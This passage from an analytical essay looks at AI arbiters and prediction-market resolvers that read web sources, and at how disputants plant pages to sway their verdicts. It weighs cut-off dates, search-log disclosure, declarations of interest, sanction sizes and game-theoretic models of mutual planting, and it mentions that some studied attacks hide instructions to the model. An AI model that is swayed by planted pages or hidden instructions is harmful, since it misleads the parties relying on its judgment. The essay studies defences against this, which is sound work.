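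Publishing the model and prompt also helps a planter, who can run them privately to test whether a draft page changes the verdict. The more consistent the model's output is, the more reliable this test becomes. Hall is right that traders should know the rules before they bet, so limiting the arbiter to sources where planters can't add pages is better protection than keeping the model and prompt secret.

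### A date cut-off

An arbiter could instead ignore any page that appeared after a certain date. This rule removes most of the danger if the cut-off falls before the parties had a reason to plant sources. It depends on reliable dates, which web archives and trusted timestamps can sometimes supply.

Even in the roof case, the cut-off date is hard to choose. A cut-off on the day the leak appeared would exclude articles that the roofer arranged during the dispute. But he had known since April that he was using a different membrane, and could have arranged an article then. A cut-off at the start of April would exclude that article too, but it would also exclude the owner's review praising the substitute, which is some of the best evidence about the phone call. A cut-off therefore works better if it applies only to pages of unknown origin. If the testing body corrects its register in June, for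 example, the arbiter should read the correction.

In a prediction market, the event normally happens after trading opens, so an early cut-off would exclude the answer. A waiting period is more practical. If the Myrnohrad contract had required the red shading to remain through the institute's next completed update, the overnight edit would have failed. Winners would have waited a day or so longer for their money, which seems a minor drawback.

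### Disclosing every page and every interest

A disclosure rule would require the arbiter to give both sides a log of its search before it decides. The log would contain each query, along with the address, a saved copy and the fetch time of each page the model read. It should also list the pages that the ranker dropped, so that the owner could point out that the testing body's register ranked eleventh when the model read only ten pages. The saved copies would remain available even if someone later deleted the originals.

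The parties then need time to respond. The American Arbitration Association gives a respondent ten business days to answer a claim in its AI-led process, and a version that searches for evidence could add a similar step after the search. That would slow down a service whose main attraction is speed. To limit the delay, the arbiter might also mark the few pages it is likely to rely on.

Disclosure can also help an attacker, as it did in the Fact2Fiction experiment. It gives a party in a single arbitration little help if the arbiter closes its search before releasing the log. But if a prediction market publishes a log for every contract, traders can learn which sites its resolver reads and use that knowledge on the next contract. Disclosure still seems worthwhile, because a determined attacker can learn much of this by querying the search tool, while an honest opponent has no other way to see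 the evidence.

Under a duty to declare interests, each party would also have to state whether it wrote, edited, requested or paid for any page in the log. The roofer would have to admit that he asked for the blog article or lie about something he certainly knows. If he lied, the owner would have to prove only that he arranged the article, not what he intended by it. Exxon would have had to disclose its funding of the academic articles to the court.

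The duty wouldn't cover everyone. A manufacturer that runs a front site on its own initiative isn't a party, and the roofer may know nothing about it. Anonymous bettors can make declarations too, but they risk little by making a false one if nobody can identify them.

If the duty works, it also helps honest parties, such as a small manufacturer with one genuine article, because the arbiter can give that article more weight when everyone expects liars to get caught. If declarations and sanctions lowered the chance of planting from 10 to 1 percent, the trade article about an obscure product would multiply the arbiter's odds by 5.4 instead of 1.4.

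### How large a sanction must be

The size of the sanction needed to deter planting depends on how much a party gains from it and how often it is detected. Suppose a party can plant a source for $14, and this adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning $5,000. The extra chance is worth 0.10 × $5,000 = $500, so planting gains $486 on average. If the other side detects one attempt in ten, the sanction must exceed $486 / 0.10 = $4,860 to deter planting. The $14 is the price of the Fudan researchers' single purchase, and the other figures are assumptions.

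| Chance of detection | The sanction must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $48,600 |
| 5% | $9,720 |
| 10% | $4,860 |
| 50% | $972 |

With a 10 percent chance of detection, the sanction would have to exceed $17,860 to deter planting in the $18,000 roof dispute. Few small roofers could pay that on top of losing the case, so a provider would do better to raise the chance of detection than the fine. Full search logs and declarations would help detect planting.

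The calculation assumes that the planter keeps the gain even when caught. An arbiter might instead rule against anyone it catches. Suppose the planter has an even chance of winning $5,000 without planting, and a 60 percent chance if they plant and are not caught. If one planting in ten is detected, planting is worth an average of $2,700, less the $14 cost, compared with $2,500 for not planting. Planting still gains $186, so to deter it the arbiter would also have to fine planters it catches more than $1,860. Ruling against them would also take money from planters whose claims were true.

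Wrongful sanctions weaken the deterrent. If arbiters wrongly sanction 2 percent of honest parties, planting raises the risk of a sanction only from 2 to 10 percent. The sanction must then exceed $486 / 0.08 = $6,075, and some innocent people will pay it. An owner could also try to get the roofer sanctioned by planting an article that appears to come from the roofer. A provider should therefore require evidence of who arranged the page, such as a payment record, before imposing a large fine.

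At a cost of $14, planting breaks even if it adds 0.28 percentage points to the chance of winning $5,000. A filter alone would therefore have to eliminate about 97 percent of the assumed 10-point effect to remove the incentive.

Prediction markets make deterrence even harder. The bettor who threatened the Times of Israel reporter claimed that $900,000 was at stake, and raising the chance of winning that sum by one percentage point is worth $9,000. A market that knows its customers could delay paying large winnings and confiscate them if it found a planted source, but a market with anonymous accounts could confiscate them only before it paid out.

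### When honest parties plant too

A party with a true claim may plant a source because it expects its opponent to plant one. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models a similar problem between two sellers who share a market equally. In each period, each seller can try to manipulate an AI search engine at cost *c*, and an attack succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller captures the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size because users trust the results less.

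With *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.05 and β = 0.6, chosen here for illustration, a seller's profit as a share of the full market is as follows.

| | Rival doesn't attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't attack | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Seller attacks | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Each seller earns more by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, yet both earn 0.40 when both attack and 0.50 when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products. An honest seller could improve its chances of being recommended by attacking, no matter how many other sellers' pages already contained an attack.

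In Hu's model, sellers who expect to meet again can avoid this outcome. Each refrains as long as the other does, and attacks forever after the first betrayal. This works if each seller values the next period's profit at no less than a certain fraction of the present one's:

δ* = (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

For the figures in the table, δ* is 0.67. Raising the cost of an attack to 0.15 lowers δ* to 0.33, so restraint becomes easier to sustain.

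Mutual restraint is harder to sustain in a dispute over a fixed sum. The owner and the roofer will probably never meet in arbitration again, so neither has future profits to lose. Even two companies that arbitrate often would have trouble, because planting by both sides doesn't shrink the amount in dispute. β is therefore 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − 2*c*/*p*. In the $5,000 example, *c* is 14/5,000 = 0.0028, and a 10-point advantage corresponds to *p* = 0.2. To refrain from planting, the companies would have to value the next dispute at 97 percent or more of the present one. The threat of retaliation is weak because each side spends only $14 more when both plant than when neither does.

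On the same figures, an honest roofer also has a reason to plant a source. Suppose he has an even chance of winning if neither side plants. If only the owner plants, the roofer's chance falls to 40 percent, and planting a source of his own restores it to 50. His gain is again $500 − $14 = $486. He may see this as self-defence, but the arbiter then has two planted sources and no better information than before. A disclosure rule gives him a better option, because he can challenge the owner's page instead of planting his own.

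Hu also finds that some defences have no effect. An attacker who faces rising costs may not want the strongest attack. If the most profitable attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, a defence that only prevents success rates above 70 percent changes nothing. Attacks that rarely succeed can also remain worthwhile if they cost almost nothing. Hu therefore suggests penalizing attackers whether or not they succeed. By this reasoning, the roofer should face a sanction for planting the article even if the arbiter never believed it.

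In Hu's model, each seller sees whether the other attacked. Real disputants often can't, which makes mutual restraint harder. The structure of the incentives carries over to planted evidence, but the attacks' success rates don't, because the attacks in this research include hidden instructions to the AI model as well as misleading content.

### Paying for evidence

A market could also reward people for submitting evidence openly. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a prediction market in which traders can submit evidence, a probability or both. It builds on a standard formula that pays traders for moving the market's probability towards the outcome that occurs. The size of these payments depends on a setting, β, which here means something different from Hu's β. Good evidence lowers it. A trader who submits evidence without changing the probability receives,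 on average,

(β before − β after) × *H*

where *H* measures how uncertain the market is. Suppose a piece of evidence lowers β from $100 to $90. If the market stands at 50 percent, *H* is 0.69 and the evidence earns about $6.93. At 95 percent, *H* is 0.20 and the same evidence earns about $1.99 on average. People therefore have the most reason to contribute when the answer is least clear.

A language model judges the quality of each submission. For an event whose outcome an outside source will settle, the model estimates the probabilities before and after reading the evidence, and a larger change earns a higher payment. Hossain and colleagues expect the model to ignore false evidence because it contradicts information the model already has. That may work for well-known facts, but a model is unlikely to have information that contradicts a false article about the membrane's certificate. Such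 an article could change the model's estimates a lot and earn a high payment.

Under the proposal, people who submit bad evidence earn nothing but aren't penalized. Hossain and colleagues mention in a footnote that requiring a deposit with each submission might discourage bad evidence. Their main design requires deposits only from people who challenge the judge's decision to accept or reject a submission. A challenger who wins gets the deposit back with a small reward, and one who loses forfeits it.

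Hossain and colleagues also describe markets that settle from the evidence, for questions that no outside source will answer. Once enough evidence has arrived, the market draws the winning answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence. At a temperature of 0.5, one of the possible settings, an answer supported by 80 percent of the evidence would beat a rival supported by 20 percent only about 77 percent of the time. A roofer with a much stronger case would hardly accept a 23 percent chance of losing. False evidence could also shift the odds directly, and they acknowledge that their verification needs substantial work before anyone uses it with real money.

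Arbiters' best option here is to pay people to submit evidence, because a submission can include a name and a declaration of interest. Payment would give a retired meteorologist with a hail reading a reason to send it to the arbiter instead of leaving it for a search to find. It wouldn't stop a bettor who expects to earn more from a planted page than from an honest submission. A deposit could, but by the earlier calculation it would have to exceed $4,860 if the detection rate were 10 percent. Few people would risk that much to earn $6.93 for an honest document.
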